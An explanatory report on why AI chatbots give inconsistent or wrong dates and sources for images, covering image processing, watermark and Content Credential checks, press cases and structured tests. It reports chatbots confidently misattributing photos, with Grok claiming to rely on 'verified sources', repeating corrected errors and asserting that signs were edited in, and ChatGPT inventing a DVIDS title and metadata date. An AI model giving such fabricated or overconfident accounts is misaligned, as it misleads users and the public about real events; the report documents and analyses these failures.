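# Why AI models give inconsistent answers about when an image was made, and what they know about their own recent outputs

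## What a model can go on when asked when an image was made

People show photographs to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and ask when they were taken, whether they are real, and whether the chatbot made them. The answers are often wrong, and asking twice can produce two different dates. A misdating is a wrong date for an image or for the event it shows. A misattribution names the wrong event, place, author or generating system as the image's source. Either error can have several causes. The picture may hold too little evidence, the model's training material may be old or cover some parts of the world far better than others, or the chatbot may have no record of what it produced an hour earlier. Users can't tell these causes apart because they all lead to a confident wrong answer.

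Some of the disagreement, though, comes from ambiguity in the question. Suppose someone asks an image generator one morning for a faded colour snapshot of a family picnic in 1974, with the month and year printed on the white border. She takes a screenshot of the result that evening and posts it a week later. If she then asks when the picture was made, 1974 is a fair answer for the period shown, and that morning is the right answer for when the image was generated. The screenshot file dates from the evening, and the post from the following week. A chatbot that answers "mid-1970s" once and "recently, with an AI tool" the next time has contradicted itself only if both answers address the same meaning of the question, and the user's wording rarely makes clear which meaning is intended.

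A real photograph can also have several dates. A print from 1974 may have been scanned in 2009 and posted online in 2015. Most people who ask want to know when the image was taken or generated, but a newspaper reader often wants the date of the event. Anyone counting a chatbot's errors first has to choose which of these dates to treat as the right answer.

### How an image gets into a model

A chatbot, the whole product a user talks to, consists of a model, its instructions, the conversation history and any tools. The part that handles the picture is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text (some can also produce images).

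Before the model processes a picture, software shrinks it if it is too large and divides it into a grid of small squares called patches. In *Vision*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, a patch is 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 36 by 36 patches, or 1,296. In an example from OpenAI's cost calculator, a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 32 by 32 patches. For Gemini, Google's *Media resolution* gives a maximum of 1,120 units per image at the setting it recommends for most image analysis.

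In the usual design, a neural network called an encoder turns each patch of the image into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what the patch looks like. Software splits the user's question into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token gets a vector too. The model processes both sets of vectors together, so its computation for the word "when" can use the patches that show the car or the hairstyles. It writes the answer one token at a time, usually picking each token at random from a weighted list of candidates, which is enough by itself to make two answers to the same question differ.

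Shrinking a picture can make it harder to date. A picture of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels is reduced to 1,456 by 819 for older Claude models, about one-seventh of the original pixels, and to 2,576 by 1,449 for Claude 4.7 and later models, a little under half. Anthropic warns that resizing can make text less legible, and small text, such as a shop sign, a newspaper headline, or the month and year on the border of a snapshot, is often the best evidence of a picture's date.

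Metadata is data stored in an image file beside the picture, such as the camera's date stamp. For an untouched phone photograph, it may give the time of capture to the second. Anthropic says Claude "does not parse or receive any metadata". OpenAI's vision models have not received it either, and they do not process the original file name. So if one of these models gives a camera date stamp, the date came from the user or from a tool that opened the file, or the model made it up. The date stamp is often lost before the image reaches the model, because a screenshot does not inherit it from the original and many platforms strip metadata from uploads.

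### Four sources of an answer

A model that can't read the file's date can start with what the picture shows. Clothes, cars, telephones, street signs, film grain and colour cast all narrow down the period, but they date the scene, not the making of the image, and an image generator can reproduce all of them. The visual clues in the picnic picture point to 1974 because somebody asked for that. The only visible evidence against that date would be the mistakes generators make. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for Gemini users, lists garbled text, odd hands and teeth, and inconsistent shadows. Anthropic says Claude "cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated" and that users should not rely on it to detect fakes. This disclaimer is partly caution and is not a measurement, but companies do not often undersell their products, so it deserves some weight.

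A model can also use memorised content, meaning specific images, captions or facts from training that it can reproduce or match, rather than a general skill. It does not need to reason from the film stock to date the photograph of Buzz Aldrin standing on the Moon to July 1969, because its training data contained that picture many times with the date beside it. Getting this date right is little evidence of how well the model would date an unknown family photograph.

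Memorised content also stops at the training cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Companies release a model some months after its cutoff, and people use it for a year or longer, so there are always recent events about which the model has memorised nothing. If it is shown a photograph of last month's flood, it may match it to a training photograph of an older flood in a similar street and give the older flood's date.

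The third source is the context, which is everything the model is given for one answer: instructions, earlier turns, images and tool results. A user who types "my grandmother in 1974" gives the model a date, which may be wrong. The context usually opens with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions and may state today's date. If it does not, the model has only its training to go on when interpreting "recent" or "last year", and it may assume a year well before the current one.

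Tools are the fourth source, in chatbots that have them. A web search can find the news story behind a picture. A reverse image search looks for earlier copies online and can settle some disputes, since a photograph that was on a website in 2015 cannot show an event of 2026. Finding no earlier copy of the picnic picture would not show that it was generated this morning, since a print that had spent fifty years in a drawer would probably have no copies online either. A program that opens the file can read the metadata that the model never received, and a watermark detector can look for a generator's mark. Whatever a tool finds enters the context, usually as text, and the model uses it in its answer.

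Users often cannot tell from a reply which of the four it rests on. When Google added watermark checks to its chatbot, Kohli and Richardson (2025) explained in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that Gemini would look for the mark "and use its own reasoning" to answer. A detector's finding and a guess from visual clues can therefore appear in the same paragraph and in the same tone, which matters for the cases where Gemini has contradicted itself about the watermark in one image.

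### When the chatbot made the picture itself

Whether a chatbot has any basis for recognizing a picture as its own depends on how it made the picture and what the software kept afterwards.

Some chatbots call a separate image generator. When OpenAI put its DALL·E 3 image model into ChatGPT in 2023, the language model wrote a description of the picture, the software passed the description to DALL·E 3, and the image went to the user. In a setup like this, the description stays in the language model's context, perhaps with a note that the job succeeded, but the picture is there only if the product feeds it back in. If it doesn't, and the user asks which year the border of the snapshot shows, the model can answer from the description, but it will be wrong whenever the generator drew something else.

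Other chatbots generate the picture with the same model that writes the text. OpenAI moved ChatGPT in this direction in 2025. The model produces a numerical representation of the image, which software decodes into pixels. That representation can stay in the context for later turns to build on, but it doesn't have to, and companies rarely publish what their products retain. Claude belongs to neither group. Anthropic describes it as an image understanding model only, one that cannot generate, edit or manipulate images, so Claude would be wrong to claim that it generated the picnic snapshot.

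Even within a single conversation, software assembles the record that a model uses. The model does not retain the conversation between turns, so the chatbot's software sends the history again each time. Anthropic's guide counts "images from earlier conversation turns that you resend" towards the limit for a request, and Claude can use every image that is resent. Meta tells developers who use its Muse Spark model to put images only in the user's messages, because the model does not process images attached to other roles. A developer who wants Muse Spark to take account of a picture from the chatbot's own turn would therefore have to send it as though the user had supplied it. The record would then no longer show whose picture it was, unless the developer added that in words. Text can be misattributed too. With some models a developer can insert a prefill, which is text placed in the model's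 turn as if the model had written it, and the written history alone does not show that the model didn't write it.

A new chat normally starts without any of this. If the user from the example opens one tomorrow, uploads the picnic picture and asks "did you make this?", the model receives a grid of patches and a question, just as it would for a stranger's holiday photograph. Generating the picture left no trace in the model, because using a model does not change it. Only further training does, and Anthropic states that it does not train on uploaded images. Some chatbots have memory features that store notes about the user or search earlier chats, then place what they find in the context of the new one. The model may then have a line such as "asked for a 1970s picnic photo on Tuesday", which makes a yes more reasonable but does not identify the picture, since someone else's 1970s picnic would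 fit the same line. Some products also show the user a gallery of past creations, but the model does not automatically receive its contents.

Without a record, a model could get the answer right in two ways other than by luck. One is self-recognition, which means telling its own outputs from those of people or other models by their style. The other is introspection, which means reporting its internal state in a way that depends on that state, rather than guessing from outside evidence. Researchers have tested both, mostly on text.

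### SynthID and Content Credentials

The more dependable evidence of an image's provenance (who or what made it, when and where, and how it was later changed) is outside the model, in marks that cameras, editing programs and image generators attach to their output. Two kinds of mark are now in wide use.

SynthID, which Google introduced in 2023, marks an image's source with an invisible watermark. It alters the pixels very slightly, in a pattern that only a detector can read. Content Credentials are signed metadata that follow an open standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). They are also used outside AI. Google's Pixel 10 phone, for example, attaches them to ordinary photographs when they are taken.

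OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company uses both Content Credentials and watermarks. Content Credentials carry more detail, but a screenshot, a change of format or an upload can remove them. A watermark carries less detail but is more likely to survive these changes. According to OpenAI's help page, a Content Credential can include the time of creation. The sample SynthID result in Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* reports that Google AI made or edited the file and that further edits may have followed, but it doesn't give a date. If ChatGPT produced the picnic picture, the file that the user downloaded this morning should carry both marks, and its credential may give the date. The evening's screenshot has lost the credential but has probably kept the watermark.

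Access to the detectors widened considerably during 2026. At the start of the year, an ordinary user could ask Gemini to check for Google's own watermark but could check for little else. On 19 May, Richardson and Kohli (2026) announced in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* that Google was bringing the same check to Search, and later to Chrome, and adding a Content Credentials check to Gemini. That day OpenAI began putting SynthID into images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, and opened a public checker for its own output. According to International Business Times Australia's *Google Launches SynthID Detector Worldwide*, Gemini could detect only Google's watermarks, and OpenAI's site could detect only those from OpenAI products.

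In early October Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone, after limiting it to journalists and other testers. The site reads watermarks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao. Engadget's *Google's AI detection website is now available* notes that it is free but requires a Google, OpenAI or Apple login. Infobae's *El iPhone empezó a marcar con una huella invisible de Google* (2026) reports that Apple's tools began adding Google's watermark on 26 October, with the iPhone update iOS 27.2. The iPhone has no built-in detector, and Apple sends its users to Google's.

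The check inside the chatbot still seems to cover fewer AI generators than the website does. Google DeepMind's October product page, *Google SynthID*, describes the check in Gemini, Search and Chrome as one for content made with Google's own AI. Gemini may therefore report a ChatGPT picture as unmarked while the Detector reports it as marked, even if both checks are working correctly.

A positive result from the Detector also needs careful reading, because the site does not distinguish images that AI created from images that AI only edited. Mynavi News' *自分が撮影した写真なのに「SynthID」が検出されました!?* (2026) describes an iPhone owner who finds SynthID in a photograph he took himself. Apple's tools for widening the frame or shifting the viewpoint add the mark, but cropping does not. Apple's tool for erasing objects adds it if the erased area is large; small erasures left no mark in tests by the website MacRumors,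 which Infobae reports. A family could therefore scan a print from 1974, widen it a little on a phone, and get a positive result for a photograph more than fifty years old. The result would be correct, because AI edited the scan, but it would mislead anyone who used it to date the photograph.

A missing watermark proves even less. Meta and Microsoft were not part of the scheme when the Detector opened, and Meta's own experimental checker recognises only images from its latest models. Images made before a company joined have no watermark. Heavy compression, cropping or added noise can degrade a watermark, and the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, points out that people have built tools that they say remove SynthID. Google also sells businesses a detector that does not depend on a watermark. According to InfoQ (2026), it analyses noise patterns and other traces in the pixels,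 and is meant to recognise images from other companies' popular models as well as Google's. But such traces are statistical evidence, and an ordinary user does not reach this service by asking a chatbot.

The companies differ somewhat on what to tell people when a check finds nothing. OpenAI's tool draws no definite conclusion. Google's help page for Gemini, in the copy from August 2026, said that an undetected watermark means Google's AI did not create or edit the image, but it also said that many alterations can defeat detection and that a very small edit may carry no detectable mark. OpenAI's approach is safer. If the picnic picture had come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID, SynthID detectors would find nothing. A chatbot that treated "no watermark" as "real photograph" would then have only the orange cast and the printed border to go on, and would answer 1974.

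## Press reports of misdated news photographs and footage

News photographs are better for testing chatbots than family snapshots because their dates are on record. Agencies such as Agence France-Presse (AFP) and the Associated Press (AP) file each picture with the photographer's name, the place and the day, so a reporter can compare a chatbot's date with the caption. Reporters have done this many times since 2025, mostly with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs inside his social network X. Users tag Grok under a post to ask where a picture comes from, and it replies publicly.

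### Gaza, July and August 2025

On 2 August 2025, the AFP photographer Omar al-Qattaa photographed Mariam Dawwas, a nine-year-old who weighed nine kilograms, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Grok told X users that the picture showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, in October 2018. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) reports that, when challenged, Grok replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." Grok later acknowledged the mistake, but repeated it when people asked the next day. Critics accused Aymeric Caron, a left-wing French member of parliament who had posted the photograph, of spreading disinformation. AFP also tried Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral AI, which made the same error of placing Mariam in Yemen.

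Shortly before this, Grok had also misattributed photographs of another starving child in Gaza to Yemen. The US senator Bernie Sanders posted two photographs, and when a user asked what year they were from, Grok answered that they showed children in a hospital in the Yemeni port of Hodeida in 2016. Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, traced them to AP's Jehad Alshrafi, who took them on 23 July 2025 in Gaza City's Shati refugee camp. The boy is two-year-old Yazan Abu Ful. Press accounts of the error name two photographers, apparently because two agencies had pictures of him.

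The other photographer is al-Qattaa. Orsini and Mahieddine describe a July picture of his that Grok also identified as taken in Yemen in 2016. Internet users then accused the newspaper Libération of manipulation for printing it. Orsini and Mahieddine don't name the child, but the Belgian broadcaster VRT, quoted in Eurovision News Spotlight's *The Gaza hunger crisis*, found that al-Qattaa photographed Yazan in the same camp on the same day. The Sanders pictures are therefore Alshrafi's, but they and the Libération picture probably show the same child, Yazan.

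Grok wrongly placed a third Gaza picture in Iraq. AP's Abdel Kareem Hana took it on 26 July 2025, and it shows a girl pleading for food at a community kitchen in Gaza City. Grok's replies described her as a Yazidi, a member of a religious minority, fleeing the Islamic State group in August 2014, but they gave different days. DW's *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025) quotes one reply that gives 10 August, near Sinjar mountain, with the girl on a truck. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, quotes another that gives 11 August and credits the Reuters photographer Rodi Said. Dirga also found a Facebook post, apparently copied from Grok, that gives 13 August at the Fishkhabour border crossing.

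After users objected, Grok posted a correct answer on 28 July, giving Hana's name, the date and the city. About thirty hours later it again said the picture was confirmed to show a Yazidi girl in Iraq. By then many people on X were citing Grok as proof that the press had passed off an old picture as new. DW found users citing such replies to argue that hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported.

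### Los Angeles, June 2025

ChatGPT made a similar mistake a few weeks earlier, and added a false source. On 9 June 2025 the San Francisco Chronicle published photographs of troops deployed to Los Angeles sleeping on floors, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two of them. One X user thought they looked too grainy to be new and posted ChatGPT's analysis, which placed the troops at Kabul airport during the evacuation of August 2021. The analysis gave the picture a title, "Afghanistan Evacuation (image 1 of 3)", a metadata date of 19 August, and a publication date of 22 August on DVIDS, the US military's picture service.

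Tuquero (2025), in *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*, searched DVIDS for those days and found neither photograph. Reverse image searches found no copy older than 9 June. Grok also linked the pictures to Afghanistan. The user who had posted the analysis eventually found the Chronicle's story and withdrew her claim, but others had already repeated it in posts and a video.

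OpenAI's vision models receive no metadata, and a photograph from June 2025 would have no reason to carry a 2021 date. ChatGPT therefore either took these details from a page about another photograph or made them up. Hany Farid is a media forensics specialist whose team authenticated the photo. He recalls in Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025) that ChatGPT told people the photo was fake. That would be a second wrong answer about the same picture, unless Farid used "fake" loosely to refer to the Afghanistan claim.

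### Glasgow, March 2026

On Sunday 8 March 2026, fire destroyed a building near Glasgow Central Station. The same day, eight days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, a Turkish-language account on X posted a video of the fire as "firefighting efforts" in Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. When a user asked Grok about the video, Grok described "a major blaze in a Tel Aviv building" and called the scene consistent with falling missile debris, in a reply that was later deleted. According to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, Grok then said the video showed a residential fire in Tel Aviv in 2024.

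Another user asked about a genuine photograph from the scene, and Grok repeatedly called it AI-generated. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact traced the photograph to a street near the station and matched the video to a clip the BBC had also used (*Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv*, 2026). Grok eventually posted an apology for misidentifying the video.

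Two other chatbots got the video wrong in a trial by Full Fact. Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims it was checking, and logged 39 major errors in five months. ChatGPT answered that the video "matches footage first posted by Israeli outlet N12 on October 26, 2024" and showed a residential fire on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv. Gemini 2.5 Pro also said the footage was from October 2024.

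The date ChatGPT gave is that of a real fire. Duke (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Fire At Tel Aviv Munitions Storage Building*, found a video of it that an X account had posted on 26 October 2024, the day the Jerusalem Post reported a fire in a residential building on Corkidi Street. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, other accounts reposted the video as new, one claiming that Tel Aviv was burning down and another guessing that the building stored munitions. Duke's fact check dated the video to 2024. A little over a week later, ChatGPT and Gemini mistakenly gave that answer about a different video.

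OpenAI and Google both objected to the trial. Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's articles were already online for a chatbot to find, so the retest is weak evidence of what Gemini would have answered on the day of the fire. OpenAI also objected to the use of a developer channel, and added that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files. The objection about links matters more, because ChatGPT may never have processed any of the Glasgow video.

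### Where the wrong dates may have come from

The evidence suggests that Grok matched the Gaza pictures to older, widely published photographs of similar scenes. Its details about the girl resemble real captions. Reuters' *Iraq's Yazidis who escaped Mount Sinjar haunted by horrors* (2014) has Rodi Said's photograph of displaced Yazidis on a truck near Sinjar mountain on 10 August 2014. VOA's *Events in Iraq* shows Yazidi children on a donkey near the same mountain on 11 August. Reuters' *A brief encounter* has Youssef Boudlal's portrait of a Yazidi girl, taken in Fishkhabour. None of these is Hana's picture, and Dirga, who looked through the two photographers' work, found only girls who were of a similar age or vaguely resembled her. Grok may have matched the type of scene and then filled in the caption from whichever similar picture came up, which would explain why the day kept changing.

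A spelling mistake also suggests that Grok drew on a published caption when it replied about the Sanders photographs. Atkinson quotes Grok as calling the Yemeni port "Houdieda". The same spelling appears in the Reuters captions that ABC News printed with Masri (2016), *Photos of Malnourished Children Show Horrors of Yemen's Forgotten War*, including one for a picture of a woman on a hospital bed beside her malnourished son. DW prints Grok's reply with the usual spelling, so this evidence depends on Atkinson having copied the reply exactly. Even if she did, the caption could have reached Grok through training or through a web search moments before it replied.

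"Old picture from Yemen" is also a reasonable guess about a viral photograph of a starving child, because people do reuse such pictures. On 25 August 2025, according to The JC, the Turkish broadcaster TRT World illustrated a post about Gaza with one of those 2016 Hodeida photographs. That was weeks after Grok's error, so it can't have caused it, but similar earlier cases would have given a model plenty of fact checks to imitate. Adam Berry, an AI expert at the University of Technology Sydney, told Dirga that Grok may repeat fact-checkers' phrases without properly checking anything. One of Grok's replies about the girl cited "multiple fact-checks" for the false date.

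Resemblance probably also explains an error about a video from Tehran. The video, which was real, showed fire running along drainage canals beside a boulevard after Israeli strikes in March 2026. Grok called it footage of the 2017 Skirball Fire in Los Angeles. Users posted the 2017 footage for comparison, and X's head of product told Grok to revise its answer. In its next reply, Grok kept the 2017 date and said the Persian road signs had been edited in. RTÉ mentions no caption or earlier post that suggested California.

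A simpler explanation for Grok's first answer about Glasgow is that it relied on the caption, which gave the location as Tel Aviv. This can't explain the answers about the Gaza pictures or the troops in Los Angeles, where the posts gave the right place and the chatbots contradicted them. The wording of a question may still have influenced some answers. One of the people told that the picture of the girl was from 2014 had asked, "is this picture from 2014".

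The Corkidi Street answer most likely came from search results. A model is unlikely to have memorised an apartment fire that got only a few lines of news in 2024, but posts and fact checks about the fire had been circulating for a week when the Glasgow video appeared. The chatbots in Full Fact's trial evidently could find recent pages, because they often cited Full Fact's articles soon after publication. If ChatGPT had only the post's text, it could have searched for a fire in Tel Aviv, found an accurate account of the 2024 video, and applied it to a video it had not seen, in which case the mistake would have little to do with dating an image.

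Search can also find false posts. In March 2026 Grok assigned footage of a bombed school in Minab, Iran, to a 2014 attack in Peshawar and a 2021 attack in Kabul, then told some users on the same day that it was current. According to RTÉ, some X users were spreading the claim at the time that no strike had happened and that the footage was propaganda. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026) records that Grok attributed the error to similarities with the Kabul footage, but a chatbot's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause. The image of the girl in Gaza may be another example. By the time Grok again dated it to 2014, many posts on X repeated its earlier error, and a search of X could have returned them as confirmation. However, the search could also have found the corrections, and nobody has published a record of what Grok retrieved.

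Louis de Diesbach, a researcher in the ethics of technology whom AFP interviewed, calls chatbots black boxes because we do not know exactly why they give a particular reply or how they rank their sources. He says accuracy is "not the goal". A chatbot generates content, true or false, based on its training data and the fine-tuning that determines which answers it treats as good. Telling it that an answer is wrong changes neither the data nor the fine-tuning, so it can give the same answer again. He thinks a chatbot asked where a photograph of a starving child was taken might as well say Yemen, Gaza or almost any country with famine. He advises never using one to verify facts.

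Diesbach's point about corrections fits the cases well, since Grok returned to its answers of Yemen and Iraq after acknowledging that they were wrong. His point about training data helps explain why Le Chat failed on Mariam Dawwas despite being partly trained on AFP's articles, since her photograph was only days old. But his argument cannot be used to predict which wrong date a chatbot will give, and "not the goal" is too strong. RTÉ cites OpenAI research with a narrower conclusion, that training rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. A model trained that way can be accurate on many questions and still answer "October 2018" when it lacks the information to date a photograph.

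Diesbach also sees a bias towards Musk's politics in Grok, and Berry pointed to a line in its published system prompt that instructed it to assume, on controversial questions, that "subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased". Such an instruction could make Grok quicker to reject a newspaper's caption, but it can't explain why Le Chat also answered Yemen or why ChatGPT placed the troops in Kabul.

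### Which errors reach the press

Reporters tend to cover chatbot errors that involve a war, a politician or a famous photograph, and not correct answers or errors about obscure pictures. Grok's errors are also the easiest to find. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) notes that since March 2025 any X user has been able to query Grok within a thread, where everyone else can read the reply. By contrast, ChatGPT's Kabul answer became known only because the user posted a screenshot.

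Nobody can calculate an error rate from cases gathered this way. Before the war with Iran, RTÉ counted an average of 1.27 million mentions of Grok per day, and on the war's first day it counted 1.8 million. No one knows how many of these were questions about pictures, or how many of those questions got a correct answer. There is no similar count for private conversations, because the companies don't share data on how often people use chatbots to look into current events.

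The cases may also overstate how often chatbots date pictures too early, because a real photograph dismissed as old makes a better story than an old one accepted as new. Copeland's *What is a reverse image search?* adds another example of a date that was too early, US protest footage from October 2025 that Grok falsely described as old. Full Fact's trial recorded errors in the other direction. ChatGPT and three Gemini models mistook a video of a London march in September 2025 for one in May 2026, and Grok mistook a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia for an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv.

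Refusals to answer rarely lead to a fact check, so they hardly appear in the coverage. When NPR asked several chatbots about pictures supposedly from the Israel-Iran war of 2025, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly said that one image was not from that war, but attributed it to the wrong military operations. Claude said that it could not authenticate the content either way.

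## Structured tests of chatbots on the origin of news images

Structured tests avoid the bias of press reports towards striking errors because researchers choose the pictures and questions before recording the answers. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar ran the best-known test on news photographs for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University. The Columbia Journalism Review published the results in *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025).

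### Ten photographs and 280 queries

The researchers chose ten real, widely published photographs by photojournalists. They showed subjects that often attract false claims, including floods in Spain, earthquakes in Morocco and Myanmar, and destruction in Gaza. The researchers asked each chatbot whether the picture was real, where and when it was taken, and who the source was. A fact-checker could find all of this fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search.

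The researchers tested seven chatbots: Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT. They first tested ChatGPT with o4-mini-high, then reran the test with GPT-5 after OpenAI released it in early August.

The researchers put 280 queries to seven models about ten photographs, which would be four queries per model for each photograph if they divided them evenly. They sometimes gave a model the downloaded photograph and sometimes a screenshot of it, and they sometimes turned on a longer research mode such as Deep Research. Testing both versions of the picture with the research mode on and off would account for the four queries, but the article doesn't say so explicitly.

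An answer counted as fully correct only if it gave the right place, date and photographer. Only 14 of the 280 answers (5 per cent) did so. GPT-5 was fully correct just over a quarter of the time. If the queries were split evenly, with 40 for each of the seven models, GPT-5 would have given about 11 of the 14 correct answers, and the other six models about three in 240 attempts.

The 5 per cent success rate understates how well the chatbots dated the pictures. A chatbot that gave the right city and day but the wrong photographer failed, though most people who ask about a picture don't need the photographer's name. CJR reports that the models did best on the place, then the date, and worst on the photographer, so their success rate on dates alone was probably well above 5 per cent. The test also used only ten photographs. GPT-5's score may have come from three that it found nearly every time,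 and a different ten could have given it a very different score.

The models gave more answers with the longer research modes turned on, but not necessarily more correct ones. Without Deep Research, they more often declined to answer or said they were unsure. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found a similar pattern when it audited how chatbots handle false news claims. According to Puzhakkal (2025), in *OSINT Pulse*, refusals fell from 31 per cent in August 2024 to almost none a year later, as chatbots began searching the web in real time. Over the same period, the rate at which the chatbots repeated false claims rose from 18 to 35 per cent. The two tasks differ, but in both, extra searching seems to have replaced some refusals with wrong answers.

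### Describing the picture and searching for the words

A reverse image search tool such as TinEye turns a picture's colours, shapes, textures and patterns into a digital fingerprint and looks for a match in its database. If a newspaper has printed the photograph, the tool can find the page, usually with a caption, a credit and a date. Most of the chatbots in the Tow Center test instead described the picture in words, turned the description into search queries, and refined the queries until they reached an answer.

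Perplexity got only one of the ten photographs right, and it did so by searching on visual clues. Alberto Saiz took the photograph, which shows people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, for the Associated Press on 30 October 2024. Perplexity picked out a car's number plate with the blue European Union band, which suggested Spain, along with southern European stonework and the muddy brown water typical of pictures of that flood. Its searches on these clues led to the Valencia flood and the right day. It then searched for photographers who had covered the flood and found Saiz.

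Grok identified many of the same clues in the same photograph, including the number plate. It also read the words "Venice Beach" on a shirt and narrowed its search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy. The other clues pointed to Europe, so Grok answered that the picture showed floods in Venice, Italy. A person would know that a place name on a shirt doesn't show where the photograph was taken. When a model got the place wrong, it often got the date and the photographer wrong too, because its later searches were about the wrong event.

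A chatbot can describe an image accurately and still mistake it for a different one. Sergey Ponomarev photographed a wrecked house in Azgour, Morocco, for the New York Times after the earthquake of September 2023. ChatGPT's o4-mini-high, with Deep Research on, took it for a photograph of a kitchen in Kharkiv, Ukraine, hit by shelling in the early weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion. The description "photo of partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" fit both images, and the chatbot's date was about a year and a half too early. Grok could have made the same kind of mistake when it placed the girl at the Gaza food kitchen among the Yazidis of 2014.

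Some of the evidence for this mechanism is the chatbots' own displayed reasoning, which is not a reliable record of what a model did. CJR cites researchers at Arizona State University who found that such reasoning can look structured while being based on patterns from the training data. The displayed search queries are better evidence, since a query has to be in words for a search engine to use it. The kitchen example is stronger still, because a search on words could easily confuse two different rooms photographed in two different countries, while a fingerprint match would be very unlikely to do so.

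Gregorio Borgia photographed Pope Leo XIV at the Vatican in May 2025 for the Associated Press. Most of the models recognised the Vatican, but most mistook Leo for a predecessor, usually Francis and sometimes Benedict XVI, and based the date on that mistake. Benedict resigned in 2013, so a model that thought the photograph showed him in office would have dated it at least twelve years too early.

The researchers suggest that the models had seen far more pictures of the earlier popes, which made Francis the most likely answer. A training cutoff before May 2025 would make this mistake even more likely, because the model would have seen no pictures of Leo as pope. A web search could have corrected the error, but searching for "Pope Francis at the Vatican" returns pictures of Francis. Such mistakes can also happen without an old cutoff. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports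 that Google's AI Mode mistook Jorge Ramos, a former anchor of the US network Univision, for CNN's Anderson Cooper, although both men had been on television for decades.

GPT-5 was a partial exception to the mechanism. It sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search and gave the addresses of pages that contained the photograph. This probably explains much of its lead, because it did less well elsewhere on pictures it had to interpret by sight. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reports a trial in which 24 models had to identify where pictures from every continent were taken. Google's AI Mode came first, and GPT-5 was "a considerable downgrade" even in its Thinking and Pro modes. The testers had dropped five photographs because they had appeared in an earlier article, which suggests that GPT-5 could not have found copies of the remaining pictures online.

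When no copy of a picture exists, the ability to describe it becomes an advantage. Most of the models in the Tow Center test could read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a protest in Los Angeles, and used them to find the exact location. A trial by the investigative group Bellingcat found three ChatGPT models better than Google Lens at identifying places. Bellingcat's Foeke Postma told CJR that the models pick out details he might miss, such as vegetation and building styles. He uses the models for clues that he can check. Mike Caulfield, who researches online information, recommends much the same approach, and warns that a user without some expertise won't know when the model is making things up.

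### Why dates are harder than places

Signs, number plates, plants and buildings are evidence of where a photo was taken. Because most of them stay the same for years, they are weak evidence of when. A street in Valencia looks much the same in 2019 and 2024 unless something has happened there, so a chatbot usually has to identify the event before it can give the day.

The difficulty may not be only visual. In *Dataset of News Articles with Provenance Metadata for Media Relevance Assessment*, Peterka and Bohacek (2025) found a similar gap between places and dates in a test without pictures. Their News Media Provenance Dataset provides the headline, text and image caption of a news article, along with a place and date at which the article's main photograph was supposedly taken. The model must label the place and the date separately as relevant or irrelevant to the story.

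The dataset started with 200 articles. Four paid annotators gave the most likely place and date for each photograph, and GPT-4o then generated unrelated places and dates. Each article was meant to have one version with a relevant place and date, two with one of these replaced, and one with both replaced. Some versions were skipped where the annotators had found a place or date impossible to infer, which left 637 items to test on six models.

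| Model | Correct on place | Correct on date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 77% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 73% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 69% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 42% |
| Phi 3.5 Vision | 64% | 48% |

Every model did 13 to 26 percentage points worse on dates. Roughly half of the dates in the dataset are replacements, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent, and no model did much better than that.

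GPT-4o wrongly rejected the stated date, May 2024, of a photograph in an NBC News article. The article reported that a restaurant owner in Albany, New York, had come out of a coma after an attack on 29 May 2024. GPT-4o accepted Albany as the location, but when Peterka and Bohacek asked why it had rejected the date, it replied that the story was mostly about his recovery in June. They saw similar confusion about timelines in many of its answers. They also found that recent articles were often harder for the models, and suspect that this is because the events were missing from the training data.

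The task itself may explain some of the gap. When all four annotators worked on the same five articles, they gave the right place 80 per cent of the time but the right date only 56 per cent, so some of the dates that the dataset treats as relevant are probably wrong. Readers can also reasonably disagree about whether a photograph from May suits a story about June. The test suggests that a model may get the date wrong even after it has correctly identified the event and found an article about it, but for these reasons it doesn't measure how well a model dates a picture. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and several are small.

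### Real photographs called fake

Each of the seven models in the Tow Center test labeled at least one of the ten photographs AI-generated, although all ten were real. The model o4-mini-high made this mistake most often, with six photographs. When the models correctly classified a photograph as real, they often hedged with words such as "likely" or "appears to be".

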